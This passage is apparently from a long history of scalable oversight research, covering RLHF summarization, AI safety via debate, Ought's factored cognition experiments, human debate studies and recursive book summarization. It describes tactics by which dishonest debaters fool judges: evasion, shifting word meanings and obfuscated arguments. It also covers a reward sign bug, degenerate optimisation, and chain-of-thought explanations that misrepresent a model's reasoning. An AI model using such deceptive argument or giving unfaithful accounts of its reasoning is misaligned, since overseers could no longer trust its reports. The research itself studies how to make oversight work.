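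People often disagreed about which output was best. On four-way comparisons of tone and of Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice. They agreed with the hired labelers only 38 percent of the time on tone and 46 percent on summaries. The model's high scores with the labelers therefore show that it learned their preferences, but are much weaker evidence that it learned to summarize.

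These inputs were at most a few hundred words long, so a careful person could have judged every summary without help, and the experiment didn't test scalable oversight. It did show that the human judgments on which all three proposals depend can go wrong even on easy material. One lesson OpenAI drew was to ask people for something less ambiguous than a comparison, such as a description of what is wrong with a summary, or a correction. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worst and still agree that both flaws are real.

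A coding mistake caused a worse failure by reversing the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model was therefore trained to write fluent text that labelers would rate as low as possible. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and only found out when training had finished. They suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run.

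### How Irving saw the change

In 2022 Irving, by then at DeepMind, explained the move to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He, Christiano and Amodei had been working with thought experiments and toy mathematical models. But the methods they wanted to build involved people and machines talking through problems, so they had to put those methods into language to find out how they behaved. He also argued that if aligning a system in any field takes language as well as knowledge of that field, a researcher can save work by choosing language as the field.

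The team had picked summarization because everything needed to judge a summary seemed to be in the article itself. Irving told Filan that this turned out to be wrong. A good summary may have to explain a technical term that the article leaves undefined, or convert a sum of money into another currency, and the writer has to look those things up elsewhere. In the 2018 game only the debaters speak, and the human judge gives a verdict at the end. By 2022 Irving had come to think that the judge obviously needs to talk too, to ask questions and to say what they currently believe so that debaters can correct a misunderstanding.

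He still had not built a full multi-round debate between language models. In the 2019 interview he had described another way to make progress, one that didn't need better models. People could play the debaters, with expertise or information the judge lacked, and researchers could see whether the judge reached the true answer.

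## Experiments in which people played the part of the AI

Irving made the full case for this approach with Amanda Askell, a philosopher who then worked at OpenAI, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). They separated the uncertainty about debate into a machine learning question, whether self-play leads models to good strategies, and a question about human judgment, whether a person can tell which of two skilled debaters is honest. Researchers could study the second question without waiting for better models.

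Irving and Askell thought of debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out will judge better with an honest debater's help, but one who likes to have the bias confirmed gives both debaters a reason to appeal to it. They guessed that debate improves on the judge above some threshold of judging ability and makes things worse below it. They did not know which side of the threshold most people are on.

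Having people play the debaters resembles the Wizard of Oz technique from interface design, in which a hidden person plays the part of software that doesn't exist yet, except that here nobody would hide the substitution. Without AI, the experiment is ordinary social science, and a psychologist with no background in machine learning can run it.

The experiment has to test whether the winning strategy is honest, not just whether honest debaters win. If experimenters pick debaters at random, the honest ones may win only because few people have practiced lying. Using experts in a subject is particularly risky, because they are trained to get things right and may be bad at building a consistent false story. Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would suggest a method works when it would later fail with AI systems that lie fluently.

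Choosing the question is also difficult. The experimenters must know the true answer, the judge must not, and the false answer has to sound plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, but neither debater should be able to write out a complete proof within the length limit. The judge also needs something to check, so two people who saw a coin land cannot usefully debate the result in front of somebody who didn't see it. The liar's voice, face or hesitation should not give the lie away, because an AI system may have no such tells.

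Irving and Askell had informally tried two such games. In the first, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew to mark where things were. They could lie about everything except one pixel each, which they revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won by forcing disagreement about smaller and smaller regions of the picture. But a judge could also spot the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, which is easy for an honest person and hard for a human liar. A trained model might have no trouble inventing details that quickly, so Irving and Askell did not want to run a full version without help from people who design such experiments professionally.

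In the second game, two experts in theoretical computer science debated before a lay judge. One early question was whether fast algorithms can solve more problems if they make random choices. The judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The judge had said little during the debate, so the honest expert never learned of the misunderstanding and didn't correct it. In the next debate, on how quickly quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic puzzle, the judge could interrupt with questions throughout. Several other people then read the transcript, and all of them identified the honest expert. This was only one debate, and Irving and Askell warned readers not to treat the transcript as data. It does show where Irving's later view that judges need to talk came from.

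### Ought's attempts to split up thinking

Amplification divides a question into parts, and each part has to make sense to a worker who sees nothing else. Ought, a nonprofit research organization, tested this with people in place of the copies of the model. It called the idea factored cognition and described the workers as agents "who don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018).

Late that year Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with a web application called Mosaic. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations, and nearly all the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. A participant opened a page with one question and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or write subquestions for others to answer. The group solved only a few of the questions it attempted. Ought (2018)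 estimated that a question one person can answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours.

The time limit was a poor way to make people split up the work because it made them frantic. Ought planned to limit how many characters each person could read and write instead. It also added "oracles," participants who had read everything and could answer the less interesting subquestions directly, so that the others could spend their time on the ones where splitting might fail. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard," but warned that these sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

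In a second experiment, players worked in turn on programming puzzles from the website Project Euler, without a tree of subquestions. Each had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to a stranger. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 volunteers put about 48 hours of work into 40 puzzles and solved four. They estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes.

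One player later described opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the puzzle. The theory of factored cognition would predict this, but the four solved puzzles are weak evidence about it. Some of the volunteers could not have solved these puzzles alone either, and most were new to the format. Goldhaber thought it unclear whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame.

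#### From answering questions to checking answers

In March 2019 Ought changed the task. Participants would now split up the work of deciding which of two answers was better, rather than the work of answering a question. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, rebuilding that ability from small pieces is wasteful. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, which is also an assumption of recursive reward modeling. And a judgment about which answer is better can serve as a reward for training, whereas a demonstration only gives a model something to copy.

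The trees of subquestions had also grown too large. To keep them manageable, Ought had considered a design already close to debate, in which an adversary would choose which branches to explore and win if it found a place where splitting a question fails.

In the new experiments a judge had to decide, for example, what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, less than the full review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question got an honest and a malicious reply, and a new judge with the same reading limit had to choose between them, so one question could lead to a long chain of others. Only quotations from the review were guaranteed to be genuine.

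Ought could not show that this worked reliably. In an extreme case, a tree grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and its top question still had no answer after more than two months. In response, Ought required the two experts to agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest, much as debate follows a single line of argument. Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good questioning strategies by playing to win. The strategies they found mostly depended on the details of this game and of music reviews, so Ought decided to have its staff design them instead.

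#### Judging one step of an argument

The last of these experiments, Ought (2020), was smaller and easier to measure. It used 51 of Roger Ebert's movie reviews. An expert read each review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. If the judges rejected any step, the claim counted as false.

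Several people judged each step and often disagreed widely, so Ought needed a rule to combine their estimates. The table gives results for the rules that worked best at each length. Ought chose these rules after collecting the data, aiming to wrongly accept very few claims. The last row leaves out two reviews for which Ought had too few judgments.

| Argument that the judges checked | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
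|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments helped, since rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, but how much they helped is uncertain. The rule behind the last row takes nearly the lowest estimate for each step and rejects the claim if that falls below 23 percent, so one very skeptical judge can lead to rejection. When Ought instead required the middle estimate for every step to exceed 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent. Ought called the method brittle and could not tell whether the longer arguments were better than the shorter ones.

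The mistakes show where splitting an argument loses information. One false claim was that a movie is about a group of high-school activists. Its supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats." The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which a reader of the whole review would know because, for example, one of them has finished college. But that evidence is scattered over the review, and the second expert could answer only with short quotations, so the reply didn't show that the "kids" were adults. In other cases the argument lacked evidence for part of the claim, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing. The honest debater in the digit game had the same trouble with blank spots.

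Ought proposed letting the second expert explain as well as quote, and building deeper trees, but it did not continue this work. In a 2022 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought explained that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, the team could not tell whether it had chosen the wrong task or whether splitting did not solve the problem. By then it was building Elicit, a research assistant that splits questions about scientific papers into smaller ones and uses language models to handle them. Ought argued that the team could learn which tasks matter from working on an actual product.

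### Physics debates at OpenAI

OpenAI had announced along with the 2019 essay that it was hiring social scientists, and in the second half of that year Beth Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang ran debates with human experts. They illustrate the problem with a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, and who therefore gives lazy and wrong answers. An AI system that knows more physics than its raters would do the same if its reward were based on their ratings. If a set of rules can make honest answers earn the physicist the most, the same rules might work for training the AI system.

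The team first showed transcripts of free-form debates, with statements of up to 350 characters, to workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They planned to compare the workers' accuracy with their guesses before reading anything and with their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which could be right or wrong. The workers rushed. The team replaced them with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but these judges were still not reliable. So the team set statistics aside for the time being and adopted a much higher standard. Judges should find the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide, and it should be clear to everyone involved that the liar has the worse position.

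The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require an understanding of concepts and very little calculation. One asks whether the water level goes up, down or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and that the debaters understood deeply. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody could find a convincing explanation of why. Debate is of little use when the debaters know only the result.

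#### How the dishonest debaters won

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) found in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that honest debaters often could not make a dishonest opponent address the flawed part of an argument. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked their own, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered. The two sides often ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

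Some dishonest debaters also divided the problem up in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but, within that division, led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked this account did worse than one who could present their own.

Barnes and colleagues therefore imposed a stricter format. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then write objections to each other's arguments. A debater can concede an objection or dispute it. One disputed objection becomes the subject of a new round, and this repeats to a fixed depth. To make the test hard, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. The judge decides the entire debate on the last and narrowest disagreement, and may assume that at least one debater is completely honest.

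This stopped much of the evasion, but it made a different trick more effective. Debaters can't define terms precisely in 250 characters, so a liar can change what a word means depending on which step of the argument is challenged. Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble floats in a full tub, and the liar argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it may well displace more water, but only water that the air displaced before, so nothing spills. If "the iceberg" includes the air, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The liar means only the ice when challenged on the first step, then includes the air when challenged on the second. The honest debater can explain this to the judge, but the explanation takes more words and attention than the format allows, and in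 practice it did not reliably work.

#### Cross-examination

To address this, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment the opponent made the claim. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks that copy whether "displacement" counts the air. The copy does not know which step will be attacked later, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it says that only the ice counts, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says that the air counts too, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increased. If the dishonest debater later uses the other meaning, the honest debater can show the judge both answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge spends no time on it unless somebody quotes from it.

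In the complexity-theory version of debate, cross-examination raises the class of problems that optimal play can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time. It also makes sense as a training method, since it is easy to keep an earlier copy of a model to question. People cannot be copied, so the human debaters approximated cross-examination by agreeing to go back. If an opponent's answer about an earlier round surprised a debater, they returned to that round, fixed the answer, and continued from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back forever.

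Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination helped in several practical examples. They gave no measured accuracy for the new rules, so it is unclear whether accuracy reached 90 percent. They had not yet tested the rules with outside judges and debaters.

A further problem had already appeared when Barnes argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She knew the dishonest answer was wrong because it would have allowed a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side supported it with an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, and she could not say which step was mistaken. Under the rules, an argument that nobody can fault counts as correct. This was an early case of an obfuscated argument, a problem that later became a main concern for the theory of debate.

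### A reading test with a hidden text

Few physics questions both fooled the judges and suited the debaters, and there were too few debates on each question for statistical comparison. To make such comparisons, researchers turned to QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions that a group at New York University had built to test whether language models can understand long texts. The texts are mostly short stories and articles of several thousand words. People who had read them in full wrote the questions, many of which are hard to answer from a quick search through the text.

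QuALITY meets most of the conditions that Irving and Askell set. Every question has a known correct answer and wrong answers written to be tempting. Debaters who have read the story know much more than a judge who hasn't, and they can quote from it to give the judge something to check. This is the same kind of information gap as in the digit experiment, with a story instead of an image. Creating it takes an hour of reading, whereas creating a similar gap in physics takes years.

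Researchers in New York were interested in debate between AI systems with a person moderating. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described the hope that whenever people rely on an answer, the process ends with a person fully understanding why the answer is right. Experiments with human writers were a first step.

### Two studies that found no benefit

Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University ran the first two studies in 2022. In the first, people who knew a story each wrote one argument for an assigned answer, which was either correct or incorrect. Other people, who had not read the whole story, then chose between the two answers. If honest arguments are generally more convincing than dishonest ones, opposing arguments should help the reader choose correctly.

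Readers were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, but they became more accurate when they saw passages that a person had picked out of the story. So the readers could use good evidence from the text, but the persuasive prose around it did not help them.

The writers in the first study could not respond to each other, so the second study added a round of counterarguments. Readers again did about equally well whether or not they saw the arguments, and Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate did not look like a helpful format for reading comprehension questions.

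### Full debates against a single advisor

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at the same university tried a version closer to the original game. They recruited debaters from New York University. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, and they took turns for as many rounds as the judge wanted. The judge saw only the debaters' statements and the short quotations they chose to reveal from the story. The judge could ask questions, and after each round gave a probability for each answer.

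In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for an answer assigned in advance, which was correct half the time. The judge could question the expert for as long as they liked before deciding. Consultancy represents people rating an AI system's answers directly, with their own skill at questioning as their only protection.

Judges picked the correct answer in 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the consultancies. The debates were 68 percent as long as the consultancies. According to Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges were also better calibrated after debates, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

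Michael and colleagues also examined what caused the judges' mistakes. In debates, 46 percent of the errors came from something the honest debater did wrong, such as missing an important piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52 percent came from the expert keeping relevant evidence from the judge. They argued that with more skilled participants, judges would therefore make fewer errors in debates and more in consultancies, since a better honest debater makes fewer mistakes and a better deceiver hides more. This prediction assumes that the dishonest debater does not gain more from extra skill than the honest one does.

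#### Why the results differ

The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the result to any one difference, but the most likely explanation is interaction. In the two 2022 studies, the writers finished their arguments before the judge read them, so they could not know what the judge had misunderstood. The computer science debate at OpenAI had gone wrong for the same reason, and letting the judge ask questions helped. Michael's judges could ask for a quotation that would settle a point, which put a liar without one at a disadvantage. Experienced debaters may also have been better at exposing a lie than people hired to write one persuasive paragraph.

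The two studies also made different comparisons, which affects how to read the 84 percent. Parrish and colleagues compared having arguments with having none. Michael and colleagues compared two opposed experts with one who may be lying, which is easier to beat because the judge listens to a liar half the time. Their result therefore supports debate as a replacement for ordinary human ratings of a model's claims, and it doesn't contradict the finding that a reader with well-chosen extracts may need no arguments. Irving and Askell had expected comparisons between formats to carry over to AI systems better than absolute success rates would, and the ten-point gap is a comparison of that kind. But it was measured on one sort of question, with students as debaters.

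Experiments with only human participants cannot show whether training a model to win debates would make it honest or lead it to find lies that no human debater thought of. They also leave open whether a judge can supervise a debater who reasons better than any person, because the debaters' advantage in these studies was mostly that they had read or studied something the judge had not.

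## Supervising long tasks through their parts: book summaries and decomposed questions

Ought's volunteers struggled partly because nobody had worked out how to split their tasks. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI chose a task that a short program can split, summarizing entire novels. They trained GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. The people who supervised the training did not need to read the books.

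The team drew on amplification and recursive reward modeling, proposals that its two managers, Christiano and Leike, had helped to write. In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI called the project "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques."

### A task that takes too long to check

Labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. That is over 50 times as long as they took for one task after a program had split the book into parts. Wu and colleagues estimated that the hours spent on about 100,000 labels would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 books directly.

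Books are a convenient test case because researchers can check whether the training worked. Having people read a book for every training example would be too expensive, but they can pay a few people to read some books at the end. However, the labelers were short of time, but any of them could have understood a novel by reading it. The finished model also wrote worse summaries than they did. So the project tested how to supervise work that is expensive to check, but not how to supervise a system better than its supervisors.

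The team chose fiction because they believed it was the hardest kind of book to summarize. A typical sentence in a novel describes some small event, so a model can't summarize the book well by copying sentences from it, as the 2019 GPT-2 model had done with news articles. The training books came from GPT-3's pretraining data and averaged more than 100,000 words.

### Cutting a book into a tree

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, roughly 1,500 words of English. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. If it is longer, the splitting program cuts it into pieces of similar length, at chapter boundaries or other natural breaks where possible. The model summarizes each piece, and the program joins the summaries and repeats the process on the result.

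| Level | What the model reads | Longest summary allowed | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens from the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | A few |
| 3, usually the top | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

Most steps shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the model reduced the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* to 72 section summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally to a single summary of 116 words.

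Because a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense without what came before, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level, as many as would fit. When it summarized pages 5 and 6, for example, it received those pages along with the end of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues also tried adding the earlier text itself, but this worked less well because the text took up too much of the model's limited space.

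In every task in the tree, the model reads a text and some earlier summaries, then writes a summary. The researchers first trained separate models for levels 0 and 1, but found that one model for all levels did better.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

Each piece of human data came out of the same procedure:

1. The best model available summarizes the book from the bottom up, as far as necessary to produce the input for the chosen task.
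2. The researchers pick one task in the tree, such as combining twelve level-0 summaries into one.
3. A labeler reads that task's input and either writes a summary, which is a demonstration, or compares summaries that the model has written, which gives comparisons.
4. The model trains on the new data.

The model first learned from demonstrations by behavioral cloning, which trained it to predict, token by token, what the labeler had written. Then, as in the GPT-2 project, the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximize the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the cloned model. They repeated this cycle many times.

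At one stage they tried starting each round of reinforcement learning from the model the previous round had produced. The model's output became less and less varied, until it strongly favored summaries that began with a person's name followed by "reflects." After that, they started every round from the latest imitation model.

The labelers judged how much of the important content a summary covered, whether it was accurate, and whether it made sense to somebody who had not seen the input. At higher levels they also considered whether it described the larger developments in the story or merely listed events. People tend to prefer longer summaries because they contain more, so Wu and colleagues told labelers to treat each summary's length as its word limit and to judge which summary had used its words better. The researchers also supervised the labelers much more closely than the GPT-2 project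 had. Labelers earned an hourly wage, went through extensive training, often got detailed feedback from a second labeler, and talked with the researchers on Slack.

#### Is it better to show or to choose?

Because the same people supplied both kinds of data, Wu and colleagues could test whether the model learns more from demonstrations or from comparisons.

For a level 0 passage, a labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text, 4 minutes to write a summary, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Labelers usually made three comparisons per passage, so each comparison, including its share of the reading time, took about a third as long as a demonstration. A comparison gives the model at most one bit of information, whereas a written summary may give it thousands.

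The researchers ran the test on passages from the beginnings of books, using a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each significantly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, even before allowing for the time that comparisons saved. Once a model writes reasonably well, a judgment on its own attempts seems to help it more than another demonstration. The test covered only the easiest kind of task in the tree, with a small model and one round of reinforcement learning.

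OpenAI had concluded from the GPT-2 project that it should ask people for something less ambiguous than a comparison. For the book summaries, labelers also marked the exact words that were inaccurate, confusing or covered the content poorly. Training the reward models on these marks first did not improve them, though Wu and colleagues considered the attempt very exploratory and wanted to pursue the idea.

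### How good the summaries were

The final test used the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to Goodreads, a website for readers. GPT-3 had not seen any of them. Two labelers read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Every model wrote three summaries of each book. Changing where the program cut a book was enough to change the final summary considerably.

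Over 5 percent of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries got a rating of 6, which OpenAI says is about the average for summaries written by people. Over 15 percent got a 5. With 120 summaries to rate, 5 percent is only a handful, and the model's average was still significantly below the human one. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation alone at this size, but the improvement was smaller with 6 billion parameters.

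Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* was one of the new books, and Wu and colleagues print the highest-rated summary from each source. The human writer follows Obama from his childhood in Hawaii through his marriage and the Senate to the 2008 election. The model trained by reinforcement learning begins with the election and covers his health care law, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. It leaves out his earlier life, but its parts fit together. The model trained only by imitation mentions his student days and a voter project, introduces a woman named Laura whose breast cancer has spread to her bones, then turns to policy in the Middle East. The model presumably took Laura from a single passage and kept her in at every level, but the final summary doesn't explain who she is.

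Even the better summaries often read like lists of events. Summaries of complete books were also rated significantly lower than those from any of the separate tasks, because mistakes at every level carry into the final summary. For example, if each of four levels preserved 90 percent of the important facts, the final summary would contain about two thirds of them.

#### Answering questions from a summary

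Wu and colleagues also tested whether the summaries contained enough information to answer questions from NarrativeQA, a dataset about books and movie scripts. They gave a separate question-answering model the summaries in place of the full text. The model did better with the level just below the top, where several longer summaries together cover the book, than with the final summary. An earlier system that searched the full text scored about one and a half times as high on the main measure of overlap with the correct answers. OpenAI originally claimed a stronger result, and corrected the claim when it learned of this kind of prior work.

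In one control, the researchers gave the original GPT-3 the questions without any summary, and it did extremely well, evidently because it had learned about many of these stories in pretraining. A high score on questions about well-known books is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the text in front of it. The project's results on BookSum, a collection of older books with reference summaries, have the same problem. The large models beat earlier systems by three to four points on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, but Wu and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the books, so the ratings of the 40 new books are stronger evidence.

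### Why training on the whole tree did not help

The researchers trained the model from the bottom of the tree upward. They began with passages from the opening of each book, because a labeler can't usefully judge a summary of summaries while the summaries below it are still nonsense. Once the passage summaries looked reasonable, they added the first task at level 1, which combines the opening 10 to 13 summaries. After that, they trained on tasks from the entire tree.

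Every improvement in the model changes the inputs to the higher tasks. The model may train by combining summaries that its previous version wrote, but when it summarizes a book by itself, it has to combine its own summaries, which differ from the ones it trained on. The mismatch grows toward the top of the tree and the end of the book. Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they generally found that more training on passages also led to better summaries at level 1.

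The model trained only on the opening section, about a twentieth of an average book, could summarize entire books. Further training on the full tree did not improve it. The last and most heavily trained of the 175-billion-parameter models was noticeably worse than the one before it, so Wu and colleagues used the earlier model for their other results.

Wu and colleagues had several possible explanations but could not confirm any of them. Training a model of this size cost too much for them to try many settings. The input gets worse toward the top of the tree, and labelers agreed less often when the input was less coherent, so the training signal also gets worse. Only about a third of the training tasks in the last stage were passages from the book, although passages make up nearly all the work when the model summarizes a book. The best model from this stage had become worse at summarizing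 passages and better at combining summaries. But the disappointing final model was worse at every level, which this explanation does not easily account for. They also could not rule out a bug in their code or bad luck.

This failure matters for amplification and recursive reward modeling, which depend on repeating the cycle. In the book project, people successfully trained the model on the bottom level, and then with its help on the level above. The researchers found no gain from training on higher levels, where repetition should have started to help. The model did summarize recursively, up to three levels above the text. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a model can apply a skill at higher levels of a tree of similar tasks than that people can keep improving the model by supervising one level after another.

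### What the book project changed

Wu and colleagues described their method as a version of iterated amplification that divides the task in a fixed way and starts training on the smallest tasks. They said it also counts as recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help a person judge the higher ones. Both descriptions are fair, but the project departed from the proposals in four ways that affect what its results mean.

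#### A program chose the pieces

In the book project, a program divided each text by length, whereas in amplification a person chooses the smaller questions. The model learned only how to answer, and people only judged its answers.

A person who could ask questions could have cleared up some of the model's confusion. If a character in chapter 2 is missing from the summary of chapter 1, the person could ask who the character is, and a model that has read chapter 1 could answer. The fixed tree has no way to send such a question back down.

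Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance with her, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage". Ought's judges had made the same kind of mistake about the "kids" in a movie review.

Asking better questions would probably not always be enough. In a mystery, the importance of a detail from an early chapter may become clear only at the end, after the summary has dropped it. Or a novelist may show two people falling in love through dozens of small gestures, each too minor for a chapter summary to mention, though together they are what the book is about. Wu and colleagues suspected that learning how to divide the book would not solve all of these problems, and they considered it an open problem which tasks can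 be divided at all.

#### Labelers checked each summary against its input only

A labeler at level 1 compared the new summary with the level-0 summaries that the model had read, and did not look at the book. If a level-1 summary repeated the mistake about the marriage proposal, the labeler would have to rate the summary as accurate, because the level-0 summaries contained a marriage proposal. Training would then reward the model for preserving the mistake.

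In OpenAI's sample summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it for himself. The mistake probably came from his line to the poison, "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee." A model that sees little beyond that line can easily misread it, and no later step goes back to the play. The error occurred even though the play was in GPT-3's pretraining data, as were the other works OpenAI used for its public samples.

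Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers at every level to judge how well a summary describes the actual part of the book. Labelers would use the lower-level summaries as an aid and check the original text whenever those summaries seemed confused or contradictory. The researchers thought this might reduce the buildup of errors, particularly if the model could also answer questions about the text. They chose the simpler version because GPT-3 could not read enough text at once, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

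The preferred version is also closer to recursive reward modeling. The user in Leike's novelist example judges the novel with the help of reports, but raters in the book project saw only the lower-level summaries, so their ratings of the final summary measured how faithful it was to those summaries. Only the 40-book test, after training, measured whether the final summary was faithful to the book.

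#### Each summary earned its own reward

During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward for each summary separately. A good summary of the whole book did not increase the reward for the passage summaries it was built from. Training therefore did not encourage passage summaries that would be especially useful for summarizing larger parts of the book, for instance by keeping a clue that seems trivial within its passage.

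Wu and colleagues left open whether the model could have learned to do this through longer stretches of training, in which a reward at the top also counts for the steps below. They noted that such training covers fewer books for the same amount of computation and gives the reward model material to judge that is less familiar.

Separate rewards help with oversight, however, because a person judged every kind of step on its own merits. If the only reward came at the end, the lower summaries could become whatever notes produce a good final summary, even if a reader couldn't follow them. With the method Wu and colleagues used, a reader who doubts an isolated fact in the final summary can trace it down the tree to the passage it came from.

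#### No model learned to do the whole task

Wu and colleagues did not use distillation, the step that lets amplification produce increasingly capable models. Here it would have meant training a single model to summarize a book directly. They decided that having the model take in so much text at once was too great a complication. They added that distillation would have saved little computing time, because summarizing the passages takes most of it.

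Distillation was meant to save time and also to let a model work in ways that don't follow the program's divisions, as Christiano and colleagues had wanted. A model that reads the entire book could connect the early clue with the late revelation. After training, the book model still needed the full tree of some 200 passages every time it summarized a book.

No such model existed, so the project could not test whether the trained model would beat the system that trained it. It also did not test what happens to an error when the next round starts from a distilled model. Wu and colleagues observed errors building up from level to level within one book, a related problem that is easier to inspect.

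### When the model has to find the questions

The fixed program let the researchers avoid the hardest part of the general method. Wu and colleagues also described that method, in which the model can either ask for the answer to a simpler task or, if it has enough information, respond. Their example is a request for a research report on ways to deal with climate change. The model might first ask for a list of the most promising measures. That task might then branch into separate questions about how effective it is to reduce food waste and how to keep each country from leaving the effort to the others.

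In this version the model asks one question at a time, so each question can depend on the previous answer, as it would for a person doing research. If the first answer shows that a measure is useless, the model does not need to ask what it costs. Splitting a book by length does not allow this kind of adjustment, because the pieces are the same whatever the first chapter contains.

Earlier work had used a single step of decomposition to answer questions. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues on unsupervised question decomposition and a 2019 paper by Nazneen Rajani and colleagues on commonsense reasoning. With one step, a system can turn a question such as "Which of these two writers was born first?" into two questions about dates and compare the answers. It doesn't face the difficulties that appeared in the book project, where the answers at one level become inputs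 to the next and a mistake can spread through several levels.

Whether a task divides well also determines what kind of feedback people can give once it becomes too large for them. In the book project, the human work per label did not depend on the book's length, so the same labelers could have supervised summaries of a text many times longer. If researchers cannot divide a task, they have to rely on whatever they can measure at the end. For a complicated plan, that means checking whether it produced a high score after somebody carried it out, though it is safer to judge beforehand whether the plan looks sensible. Relying on the score brings back the problem that the 2018 proposals started from.

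In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought made this distinction the center of their approach, calling for supervision of the process by which a system reaches an answer rather than the outcome. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes on task decomposition, summarizes the idea as building a system from reasoning steps that people can understand and supervising those steps. Training the whole system on its final results instead can make its reasoning opaque. The approach continues Ought's work with human participants.

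Language models can already write out their reasoning, a technique known as chain of thought, but the written steps may not be the process that produced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that such explanations can misrepresent the real reason for a model's prediction.

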